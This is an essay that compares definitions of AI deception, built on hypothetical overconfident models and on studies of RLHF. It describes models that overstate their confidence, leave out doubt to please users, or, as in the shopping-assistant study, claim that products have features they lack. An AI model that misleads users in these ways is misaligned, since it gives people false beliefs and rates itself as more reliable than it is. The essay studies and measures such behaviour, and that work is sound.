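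The word "function" follows Justin Garson's theory, in which a thing's function is whatever effect natural selection, or a comparable process, recently kept it for. When effects form a chain, the function is the nearest one. Garson therefore says the heart's function is to beat, and treats the circulation of the blood as a beneficial result. Artiga and Paternotte, like most people, would say its function is to pump blood. On Garson's view, the function of flat wording is something that happens in the reader, such as feeling sure, but if a later effect can count, the function could be to get a high rating, with feeling sure only a step on the way.

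Krstić excludes accidents and mistakes from deception, and uses an example from J. L. Austin to distinguish them. Two neighbours keep donkeys in the same field, and one decides to shoot his own. If he mistakes the other man's donkey for his and shoots it, he has killed it by mistake. If he aims at his own donkey but it moves and he hits the other man's, he has killed it by accident. Mele misled his son about the keys by mistake, so Krstić does not count this as deception.

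Each wrong answer from version A is a mistake of the same kind, but its habit of sounding sure may not be a mistake. If training kept that habit because it made raters more confident than they should have been, then the habit creates a false impression of reliability because it was selected to do so, not by accident. Version A can therefore meet Krstić's conditions even if it has no internal doubt to hide.

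Krstić discusses an animal that resembles version A. Some crayfish have large claws with little muscle, and they escalate fights as if they didn't know how weak they are. Some biologists suggest that these crayfish deceive themselves as well as their rivals. Krstić leaves this open, since the crayfish may only be bluffing, but on his account the claws are deceptive either way because their function is to mislead rivals.

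The functional view also distinguishes between being deceptive and being deceitful. People are deceptive if the function of what they do is to mislead, and deceitful if they intend to mislead. Women in Renaissance Venice used drops of belladonna extract to widen their pupils because wide pupils looked beautiful. Pupils also widen when people look at someone they find attractive, which may be why the effect was admired. If so, the drops worked by giving a false impression of interest, but the women were deceptive without being deceitful, because they didn't know this and only wanted to look beautiful. Versions A and B could be deceptive in the same way, while only version C has anything that might make it deceitful.

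### Definitions for AI systems

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition by the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. An AI system deceives a person if the person registers a signal from the system and responds in a way that benefits it and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. They add a clause so that withholding a signal, such as a hedge, can also count as deceptive. Biologists had left silence out because they mostly study animals that compete, while people expect an AI system to cooperate with them.

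Birch objects to the wording "appropriate if the signal meant X". Fleeing would be appropriate if an alarm call meant that a car full of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers doesn't make the call deceptive. The choice of X matters for unhedged answers too. If X is "this answer is correct", only wrong answers can be deceptive, but if X is "this model is right 95% of the time", correct answers can be too.

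Kenton and colleagues count an untrue signal as deception only if it benefits the system, and otherwise as an error. They suggest measuring benefit by the system's training objective, so a response benefits the system if it lowers loss or raises reward. They think the distinction is useful because errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never remove them all. But developers decide what a system is rewarded for, so they may be able to prevent deception by changing the rewards.

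Park and colleagues count the misconception about cracking your knuckles as deception. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, it is an error unless later training rewarded the model for repeating it because it convinced people. This is because the loss during the initial training on text depends on how well the model predicts the next word, not on how anyone responds to the sentence.

A more recent survey, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also takes a functional approach. A signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

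- The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver now believes.
- The receiver's belief does not match the sender's belief, though it may still be true.

As Chen and colleagues say, their definition doesn't attribute intention to the model, but its last condition still requires the model to have a belief or something that can stand in for one. Version A is as confident as its users, so there is no mismatch and no deception. Users of version B are more confident than the model, so the condition holds even when the answer is correct. Because the condition depends on the model's internal confidence, an evaluator must choose among measures of it that disagree.

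Chen and colleagues use a different standard for longer interactions, in which deception is "sustained" if the receiver's beliefs persistently diverge from the truth in a way that increases the sender's gain. Users of version A believe for 1,000 questions that the model is more reliable than it is. If the model gains from this, version A deceives them over the whole series without deceiving them in any single answer. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this difference.

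They also divide fabricated output into three kinds. A model that invents a reference because it can't look up real ones makes a non-deceptive error. If the invention happens to impress a user, who gives good feedback, but this doesn't recur reliably, it is an incidentally beneficial error. It becomes deception when the model consistently uses false information to gain trust or influence decisions.

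They propose three observable signs for identifying the last kind without inferring intent, and they count a fabrication as deception if it shows all three. First, the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender. Second, it recurs in similar situations and gets stronger over time. Third, it has a measurable causal effect on what the receiver believes and does, and through this on the sender's gain.

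An evaluator could look for the same signs in unhedged wording. Comparing topics would show whether the model drops its hedges most where doing so earns the highest ratings. Testing successive versions of the model on the same questions would show whether the pattern persists and grows. To measure the causal effect, the evaluator could show some people the unhedged answers and others the same answers with hedges, then compare how often each group accepts the answers and how it rates them.

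None of these checks measures the model's belief, so version A could show all three signs without meeting the condition about mismatched beliefs. Evaluators who used only the signs would then judge it deceptive, even though it doesn't meet the definition. The signs are closer to Krstić's analysis than to the definition, because that analysis also depends on what the wording does and why it persists.

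### Two training histories

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the answers that human raters prefer. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and raters compare an unhedged and a hedged version of each answer. In one training history, the raters can't check the answers, and they tend to choose the unhedged version because it sounds more likely to be right. In the other, the raters check every answer. They usually choose the unhedged version when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong, although some still choose the unhedged version of a wrong answer because it is shorter.

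| | Raters who can't check | Raters who check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose flat when the answer is right (75% of answers) | 70% | 70% |
| Choose flat when the answer is wrong (25% of answers) | 70% | 30% |
| Choose flat overall | 70% | 60% |

The last figure is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the model has to use one style for everything, flat wording wins in both histories, so both produce a model that always sounds sure. But with raters who check, the wording wins without misleading any of them, so misleading raters isn't what kept it going. With raters who can't check, it wins partly because they mistake wrong answers for right ones.

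Whether the flat wording counts as deception depends on how large that part must be. If the raters in the first history had been able to check, the flat version would have won 60% of the time instead of 70%, and training would still have favoured it. Misleading the raters therefore wasn't necessary for its success. Birch requires selection to have maintained the behaviour only "at least in part" because of the receivers' response, so he could count this as deception. It would not count under a stricter definition requiring that the behaviour would have disappeared if the raters had not been misled.

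On questions that the model gets right less than half the time, flat wording would survive only because it misled raters. Raters who check choose the flat version with probability 0.3 + 0.4p, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so they favour it only if p is above one half. If p is 0.4, they would choose it 46% of the time, while raters who can't check would still choose it 70% of the time.

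Raters who check answers also reward a model for using what it knows about its own reliability, while raters who can't check penalize it for this. If a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones used flat wording for the right answers and hedged the wrong ones, raters who check would prefer its wording 70% of the time, up from 60% for flat wording throughout. With raters who can't check, the same change would lower the figure from 70% to 60%. So if a model has good internal estimates of its reliability but still sounds certain on long shots, that is some evidence that its raters couldn't check. It isn't conclusive, because a model that had only copied the tone of its training text could do the same.

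A behaviour can mislead people other than those whose responses kept it going. A snake that plays dead for predators may also fool a passing animal that would never have eaten it, and Krstić counts this as deception because the behaviour's function is still to mislead. Similarly, a model that learned to sound sure because this misled raters also deceives users, even if nobody records what the users think of it.

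The two histories give the following results for versions A and B.

| | Raters who can't check | Raters who check |
|---|---|---|
| Artiga and Paternotte; Krstić | Both deceptive | Neither deceptive |
| Birch | Both deceptive | Neither deceptive |
| Kenton and colleagues | Both deceptive | Neither, unless users' reliance on wrong answers earns reward |
| Chen and colleagues, for single answers | Only B deceptive | Only B, and only if users' reliance brings the model a gain |

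A behaviour's function can also change. Feathers first helped to regulate body temperature, and birds later used them to fly. Artiga and Paternotte accept the view that a trait's function depends on what has maintained it over a recent period, which may be short in evolutionary terms. An AI's unhedged wording could begin as a copy of encyclopedia prose, with no misleading function. If developers then trained later versions on users' ratings, and users rated wrong answers highly because they sounded certain, misleading users would become part of what maintained the wording, even if the wording stayed the same.

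### What counts as a benefit to the model

Predatory fireflies benefit from their signals by eating the prey they attract, but it is less clear how a language model benefits from misleading a user. The easiest benefit to measure is higher reward during training, which changes the answers the model tends to give, much as a meal changes which fireflies survive. But reward usually stops when training ends. If a user accepts a wrong answer from the finished model, the model earns no reward unless the developers collect the conversation and train on it. Anyone who measures benefit by reward must therefore point either to reward earned during training or to reward the answer *would* have earned there.

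Kenton and colleagues also mention the possibility that the trained model has its own objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Researchers would have to infer this objective from how the model behaves in situations unlike its training. For a model that answers trivia questions without hedging, there may be no such objective to find, or several that would explain the behaviour equally well.

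Chen and colleagues give continued usage and positive evaluations as examples of gains. Counting these makes a benefit much easier to find, but the benefit may go to the company that sells the model. If the company's revenue counts, flat wording could be deceptive in both training histories, because misled users might keep coming back. Whether the same answers were deceptive could then depend on whether the model was a paid product or a free research release. The company's gain may be a good reason to hold the company responsible, but it doesn't explain why the model answers as it does.

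Artiga and Paternotte's account and Krstić's avoid the problem because they don't require a benefit, only a process that kept the behaviour because it misled people. RLHF is plausibly such a process, since it makes answers more or less frequent depending on how people respond to them. The disadvantage is that whether a model counts as deceptive then depends on its training history. In principle, the two training histories could produce identical models, only one of which would be deceptive. Nobody could tell which by testing the finished models, and a user would have no reason to care.

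Biologists studying fireflies have to reconstruct the past, but developers of language models can keep records of raters' choices and repeat part of the training with raters who have the correct answers. If unhedged wording then becomes less common, misleading the original raters helped to maintain it. What training actually rewards is a separate question, which outside researchers have to answer less directly because they seldom have the raters' records.

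## Defining deception by the speaker's state of mind

Under a functional definition, version A can be deceptive because of how its training went, even though the model is exactly as confident as it sounds. Philosophers who define deception by the speaker's state of mind think this is wrong, because for them deception depends on what the speaker believes and is trying to achieve when it speaks. The best-known view of this kind is the traditional definition, which requires an intention to cause a belief that the speaker takes to be false. Some recent writers try to make its conditions precise enough to apply to machines. Others keep the belief condition but drop the intention condition, so that a speaker can be insincere without planning to deceive.

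### Mistakes and tricks

In Thormann's example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday, so she tells John to hurry to a Tuesday seminar. John laughs at her. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday. If John later accused her of deceiving him, she could reply that she had believed it herself. Yet her words moved him away from what he would have believed with all the relevant information, which meets Tarsney's test for deception. His false belief also served her goal of not being laughed at, which is enough to meet Dung's. Applied to people, both tests therefore count an honest mistake like Mary's as deception.

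The best reason for keeping a mental condition is that a speaker's state of mind helps to predict what the speaker will do in situations that nobody has observed yet. Mary will stop saying that it is Tuesday once someone shows her the right date. Showing a swindler the truth changes nothing, because the swindler already knew it. If John had doubted the phone, Mary might have checked the date, while someone who wanted him to be wrong would have looked for another way to convince him. A label that covers both speakers loses this information.

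Defining deception by the speaker's state of mind doesn't excuse careless speakers. Marsili (2017) points out in *You don't say! Lying, asserting and insincerity* that a sincere assertion can still be improper if it is false or the speaker had no good grounds for it. A speaker who didn't check a claim may deserve criticism for that and still not be a deceiver.

Many effect-based definitions would exclude a single remark about the date because it is not a systematic pattern. Thormann's second case is harder for them to exclude. Unicode, the standard set of characters for computers, has no seahorse emoji, but people on internet forums claim it does. A model learns from those forums and represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks, the model says that the emoji exists and links to a forum post. It would presumably tell other users the same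 thing, so the error is systematic. But the model is as sincere as Mary, and it is in the same position as the speaker in version A.

### Intention as the reason for a choice

A definition of deception that requires intent is of little use for AI unless someone can say what it would mean for a program to intend something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention through the reasons for a choice, without mentioning conscious purpose. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were also certain to produce that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

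On this definition, an agent does not intend side effects, even those it foresees. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he does intend to get the money.

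An agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans and to stop people from switching it off, because it could skip either step if the coffee were already certain to arrive. This matters for deception because a false belief is usually a means, as when a swindler misleads a victim to get money.

The formal version compares two expected payoffs:

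payoff of the chosen action ≤ payoff of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the chosen action would have made it

If this inequality holds, the outcome was a sufficient reason for the choice. Some choices have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, so the definition allows a set of outcomes to be fixed together but requires the smallest set that works. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough. All three belong to the set. The charity's newsletter, which she also starts to receive, does not, because the inequality holds without it.

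Version C leaves out its doubt to please the user. Suppose flat answers please 80 users in 100 and hedged answers please 60. What the model intends depends on why users prefer flat answers. If they like feeling sure, hedged answers would also please 80 if users stayed as sure as flat answers make them. The inequality then holds, so the model intends users to be surer than they should be. If users only like short answers, hedged answers would still please 60 at that level of certainty. Their misplaced certainty is then a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car, even if the model foresaw it.

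Lawyers also use a wider notion, indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A person who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends murder. Ward and colleagues (2024) chose to capture only direct intent. A definition of deception based on indirect intent would also cover a version of C that left out its doubt to save words, if it foresaw the effect on users. This wider notion has some appeal for safety, since a model that foresees that it will mislead people and does so anyway resembles Bob more than Mary.

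The verdict also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In one of that paper's trolley cases, an agent pulls a lever and the trolley hits a person on a side track. Under the paper's definition, the agent intends to hit the person but not to kill them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that a description that doesn't separate hitting from killing suits an agent who can't imagine one without the other. Similarly, an analyst could treat a user's certainty and the user's error about the model's reliability as two outcomes or as one. If they are two, version C might intend the certainty without intending the error.

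### Intention combined with belief

An earlier definition by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, combines intention with belief. One agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

- The speaker intends to bring about the listener's decision.
- The listener believes the claim, and it is false.
- The speaker does not believe the claim.

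The condition about the speaker's belief excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call hasn't deceived the players who believe it. The condition about intention excludes accidents. If noise garbles a submarine's honest message about the position of a minefield, the crew that receives it may form a false belief, but nobody intended that.

Belief is defined here by behaviour: an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false. In one example, an army is strong with probability 0.9, and its opponent attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army would like to retreat, but it cares more about avoiding an attack, so it defends its position and the opponent takes it for a strong one. Because the army defends whether it is strong or weak, its behaviour shows no belief that it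 is strong.

The same test applies to unhedged answers. If a model would have given a different answer had it known that this one was wrong, it believes its answer and doesn't deceive anyone about the answer itself. But a model that sounds sure whatever its chances of being right resembles the army that always defends, and its wording shows no belief that it is reliable. This could be true even of version A. In this sense, A believed it was reliable only if it would start hedging after learning that its accuracy was 75%. In that case, its unhedged answers were honest mistakes.

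Ward and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that an agent's behaviour may not reveal its beliefs and intentions. They also note that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than measuring it on a continuous scale, which is a drawback when a speaker is, for example, 75% sure.

### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The definition of intention suggests an experiment in which we make an outcome certain and see whether the agent changes what it does. Ward and colleagues (2024) prove that this test identifies the agent's intentions if the agent always does what best serves its goals, however the situation changes, and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

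One of their examples is an agent that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

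Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it had intended the user to get help. GPT-4 also translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The same reasoning would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives, but Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model notice what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

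To test version C, an evaluator could tell the model that the user will treat the answer as certain however it is phrased. If the model then mentions the doubt it usually leaves out, users' certainty was probably part of why it left the doubt out. But, as with C-4, the added sentence might only remind the model of its doubt, so the evaluator would need a control, such as a sentence that mentions certainty without saying it is inevitable.

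### Generalized beliefs and desires

Thormann, whose paper is still a draft, uses less demanding versions of belief and desire that a system can have without a mind. A *g-belief* (short for generalized belief) and a *g-desire* are states that together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires when the g-belief is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that a different g-belief or g-desire would lead to different behaviour.

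A thermostat barely qualifies as having g-beliefs and g-desires. It can g-believe that the room is at 18 degrees and g-desire that it be at 21, and it may act differently if either number changes. A table doesn't qualify, because it does the same thing whatever happens. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight response doesn't qualify either, because information and motivation are not separate in it.

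With these states, Thormann defines strategic deception. A system strategically deceives someone about a claim if:

- Its behaviour causes the person to believe the claim, which is false, or keeps them from learning that it is false.
- The system g-believes that the claim is false.
- The behaviour results from a g-desire that the person hold the false belief, or lack the true one, together with a g-belief that the behaviour will have this effect.

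Mary and the seahorse model both fail the condition about the speaker's belief. Ordinary hallucinations fail the last condition, because nothing in the model aims to make the user believe anything in particular. Thormann also excludes reflexes, such as an opossum feigning death out of fear, or flattery that a model learned only because contradicting users brought bad ratings. Krstić does count a snake that plays dead as deceiving, because the function of its behaviour is to mislead.

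Thormann's definition still depends on history, since a state counts as a g-belief only if it exists because it was useful in design, training or some other selection process, and a useful state need not be accurate. Thormann suggests that a model trained to satisfy users could acquire the systematically false g-belief that all their ideas are brilliant. It might also acquire a false g-belief that it is highly reliable, if that made its answers more convincing. This would be one route to version A, because training would have selected the inflated estimate for misleading people, yet the model would sincerely hold it. A functional definition could count the result as deception, but Thormann's could not.

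The main argument for singling out strategic deception is that it is riskier. A system with the mental states it requires can track what a listener believes and what evidence they have, and adapt its behaviour to both, whereas other systems are limited to fixed habits and unsystematic falsehoods, which are easier to anticipate. This is plausible, but a fixed habit can still mislead many people.

Researchers don't yet know whether current models have such states. Thormann cites an experiment in which researchers told models either to lie or to answer honestly, and found different patterns of internal activity. When they replaced the lying pattern with the honest one, the models answered honestly. In another experiment, researchers found that models represent what characters in a story believe. Nobody has yet shown that models represent how their own answers affect a listener's beliefs, and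 that this representation drives the answer. Thormann proposes looking for this representation at the end of deceptive answers and checking whether disrupting it makes the model worse at deceiving.

### The reply from effects

Tarsney argues that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Thormann agrees, but says that strategic deception is a better sign of dangerous persuasive ability because it produces fewer false alarms. But a test can reduce false alarms by missing more cases. Users of version A believe 250 wrong answers and overrate the model on all 1,000 questions. Thormann's definition counts none of this as deception, which is a large omission if the goal is to protect users from false beliefs.

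An effect theorist can also say that Tarsney's definition classifies statements rather than speakers. Mary's remark can then be deceptive because it tends to lead people away from the truth, even though Mary deceives nobody. Thormann concedes that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception, and that Dung thinks beliefs matter more than goals in systems that have beliefs. To that extent, the two sides are defining different things.

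Chen and colleagues still disagree with Thormann about evidence. They accept that intention matters when a system's written reasoning suggests manipulation, but doubt that such reasoning amounts to genuine intention, and prefer a definition that evaluators can apply without settling the question. Thormann replies that a skilled deceiver might behave exactly like an honest system, so behavioural tests would miss the most dangerous cases. This argument is strong for systems that hide their goals but weaker for overconfident answers, because anyone who can check the answers can find the problem by comparing their wording with their accuracy, without looking inside the model.

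### Lying with partial belief

Definitions of lying usually require the speaker to believe the statement is false, which leaves out people who are unsure. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili imagines a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain that it has none, he is lying. If he is 75% confident that it does have them, Marsili thinks he isn't lying, although his statement misrepresents his degree of belief and may mislead. Version B is in this position, since it is about 75% confident and sounds 95% sure. If George is 75% confident that Iraq has *no* such weapons, he is lying, even though he doesn't fully believe that his statement is false.

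On Marsili's account, a liar is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. He considers it too strict to require that the speaker think the statement at least "probably false", because that excuses someone who thinks it 60% likely to be false. Requiring only that the speaker not believe it is too loose, because that covers people who have no idea either way. He treats an intention to deceive as typical of lies but not necessary, so a definition can depend on the speaker's state of mind without requiring any aim. Such a definition is easier to apply to language models, because researchers have several measures of a model's confidence, though imperfect ones, and fewer ways of identifying its aims.

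If version B is 75% confident in every answer, none of its answers are lies by this standard. But 75% may only be its average confidence. When a question has many possible answers, a model's best guess can easily be less than 50% likely to be right. Suppose B is 85% confident in 800 of its answers and 35% confident in the other 200, and is right at those rates. It would still get 750 of the 1,000 right.

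| | Answers | Right | Wrong | A lie by Marsili's standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% confident | 800 | 680 | 120 | No |
| 35% confident | 200 | 70 | 130 | Yes |

If a model can make assertions and hold beliefs in the relevant sense, 200 of B's answers are lies, and 70 of those happen to be correct. Another 120 answers are wrong but aren't lies. *Lying more or less* calls a statement a "partial lie" if the speaker thinks it is more likely false than true but isn't sure, and notes that partial lies give the liar more deniability. Outright lies mostly turn out to be false, so people can catch the liar, but more than a third of B's partial lies are true.

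Marsili treats lying as all or nothing but insincerity as a matter of degree, measured by the gap between the speaker's confidence and the confidence the statement expresses. If George is 75% confident in a claim, saying "certainly" overstates his belief by 25 points and saying "perhaps" understates it by 25. Marsili thinks overstating seems more insincere, because understating sounds like prudence. Version B overstates its confidence by 20 points, so it is insincere even without aiming to deceive anyone. Version A is sincere even on its 250 wrong answers. Marsili also argues that how much blame liars deserve depends on how far they violate the norm of sincerity.

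Jung (2026), in *Gradual Lies*, defines the degree of a lie as the strength of the assertion minus the strength of the belief. Phrases such as "I swear" strengthen an assertion, and "I think" weakens it. If worded confidence measures the strength of an assertion, version B lies to degree 0.20 in every answer, including the 750 correct ones, and version A lies to degree 0. B's faithfulness score falls short of 1 by the same amount, so an evaluator who measures unfaithful wording is close to measuring Jung's degrees of lying. As Jung says, people are almost never completely certain of anything. The definition therefore has the drawback that nearly everyone who makes a plain statement is lying slightly, unless such a statement expresses less than certainty.

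Jung rejects the rival view that a lie must leave the listener with less accurate beliefs, because bald-faced lies fool nobody. Like effect-based definitions, that view would also need a baseline to compare the listener's beliefs against.

### Indifference to truth

Some writers think that overconfident models are neither lying nor making honest mistakes. In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. But bullshitters still misrepresent their purpose. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a later book, Frankfurt describes them as pretending to be simply conveying information when they mainly want to shape people's opinions.

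In 2024, Hicks and colleagues applied the idea to ChatGPT and distinguished "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which is said without concern for truth but with no hidden agenda.

DeVilling's view of language models is close to the soft kind. In one example, a commercial model gave an exact time when asked for the current time in Tokyo, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to live data. DeVilling attributes such answers to RLHF, arguing that it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but gives truth no weight. On this view, an answer can be bullshit without anyone intending anything. The essay offers examples but no experiments, and its claim about RLHF is too strong, since raters who check the answers do give truth some weight.

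DeVilling also proposes dividing the confidence an answer expresses by the evidence that supports it. A ratio of 1 means the two match, and a higher ratio means the answer claims too much. If accuracy stands in for evidence, all three versions score 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.27. The ratio therefore measures overstatement and cannot distinguish an indifferent speaker from a sincere one with an inflated estimate.

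Liang and colleagues try to measure indifference directly. For a set of statements, they record how likely the model thinks each one is to be true, using token probabilities from a multiple-choice question, and whether the model claims that it is true. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

A score near 1 means the model's claims are nearly unrelated to its beliefs. A score near 0 means the two are closely connected, and the sign of the correlation then shows whether the model is sincere or systematically lying. A model that makes honest mistakes scores low, because its claims follow its beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

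They tested small open models as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant had information about each product that the shopper couldn't see, and the shopper asked about a particular feature. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
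|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues found that the model's beliefs had deteriorated much less than its willingness to report them. The model had moved towards version B, not version A. These figures show what rewarding immediate satisfaction can do to a small model, but they don't measure how indifferent commercial chatbots are.

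The index also doesn't measure how confidently claims are worded. Suppose version B assigns a 75% probability to half of 1,000 statements and 25% to the other half, then calls the first half true and the second half false. Its claims match its beliefs perfectly, so its index is 0, even if it sounds 95% sure each time. By this measure, B is not indifferent to which answer is right, but it is still indifferent to how certain it should sound. The index can't detect this because it records each claim only as true or false.

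Chen and colleagues separate bullshit from deception much as they separate lucky errors from deception. A model's unfounded statements are bullshit if it gains from them only by chance, and deception if the gains are reliable and learned. They concede that the two can overlap, for instance when indifference to truth consistently makes answers more engaging and this affects which model a company deploys.

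On this distinction, the shopping assistants' false claims, which Liang and colleagues present as bullshit, look like deception because training reliably increased them by rewarding user satisfaction. So does the confident invention that training rewards in DeVilling's account. A speaker's indifference rules out deception only if deception requires an aim to mislead, and the functional definition does not require one. Unhedged wording that a model copied from its training text would be a clearer case of indifference without deception, as long as the model gained nothing from it except by chance.

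### What people call a lie

Experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* take the traditional view that lying requires intent. Computer scientist James Hendler says a liar must intend to make someone believe something untrue, and AI systems have no intentions, so by this definition they can't lie. Natalie Bidnick Andreas of the University of Texas at Austin says that what feels like deception is often a model producing a response that sounds appropriate. She adds that confident wording makes it easy for people to assume the system is making choices. If so, overconfidence may lead users to see an unintended falsehood as deliberate.

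These are opinions, and Marsili and Thormann also base their verdicts on intuitions about examples. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, Liang and colleagues asked people to judge whether AI-written text contained four kinds of bullshit, including unverified claims. Agreement between participants was very low, at 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The studies did not ask whether the AI had lied, but they suggest that ordinary judgements may be too inconsistent to settle which definition is right.

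### Verdicts on the three versions

| | Version A: inflated estimate | Version B: doubt not expressed | Version C: doubt left out to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues (2023), with the 2024 account of intention | Not deception if it would hedge on learning its accuracy | Deception only if users' misplaced certainty is a reason for the wording | Deception if users are pleased because they feel sure, but not if they just like short answers |
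| Thormann | Not strategic deception | Not strategic deception, since nothing aims at a false belief | Strategic deception if the model wants users to overrate it and expects the omission to have that effect |
| Marsili | Sincere | Insincere, and lying where it thinks the answer more likely wrong than right | Same as B |
| Jung | Lying to degree 0 | Lying to degree 0.20 | Same as B |

Version B is insincere because it misrepresents its own confidence, but its description doesn't include an aim to mislead. Someone who thinks deception requires such an aim should call B insincere but not deceptive. Only version C can meet the stricter mental conditions for deception, and a wish to please is not enough on its own to meet them.

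It is harder to decide which version a real model resembles. Gani and colleagues tested a small DeepSeek model with three measures of internal confidence. Under Jung's definition, the model lied to degree 0.07 by one measure and 0.10 by another, but by the third it slightly understated what it believed.

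## Whether confident wording gives users false beliefs

In the running example, users give every unhedged answer a credence of 0.95, but the model is right only 75% of the time. Under an effect-based definition, this is deception only if real people form beliefs like these. Several experiments bear on whether they do, but their results differ, partly because they measured different things and partly because the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong.

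### Belief in an answer, belief in reliability, and acting

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* measured how often people rely on a model's reply when its wording expresses different degrees of certainty. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 bilingual people answered hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. With each question, they saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose either to rely on the reply or to look the answer up. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the reply 65% of the time, averaged over the four languages. They relied even more on plain openings with no hedge, such as "The answer is".

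The study estimated the risk by multiplying the reliance rate by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the result was about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which the experiment could not test because participants never saw the answers themselves.

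A reliance rate of 65% also doesn't show how sure people were, or whether they were too sure, because reliance depends on the stakes as well as on credence. Someone who thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right might rely on it every time in a pub quiz but never when the question is about a drug dose.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. Trust in a chatbot can mean believing a particular answer or believing that the chatbot is generally reliable.

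Under the definitions of Park and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Dung, the relevant false belief can be about the answer itself or about how reliable the model is. Acting on an answer is only indirect evidence of a false belief. The definitions don't specify how sure of a wrong answer someone must be to count as believing it. That problem doesn't arise for beliefs about reliability, because a person who thinks a model is right 80% of the time is mistaken if the true figure is 40%.

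Tarsney's definition avoids the problem because it is stated in terms of credences. Evidence about how people behave matters most for Ryder's definition, which applies only where users depend on the system for knowledge.

### How likely people think unhedged answers are to be right

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how strongly people believed particular answers. In their first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now old, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, the calibration error of their estimates was about 0.29, compared with 0.20 in the running example.

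People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that people gave the right one a higher estimate was about 0.6 for all three models, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same test. So the models had information about their own errors that their explanations did not convey, as in version B.

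A newer study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), found a larger gap. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see what it does. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, replied with short messages saying that it had placed the piece. The 210 participants read these exchanges and rated how likely each placement was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. Those who saw only the original messages thought the placements were 78% likely to be right on average, but only about 36% were. They gave right and wrong placements almost the same ratings.

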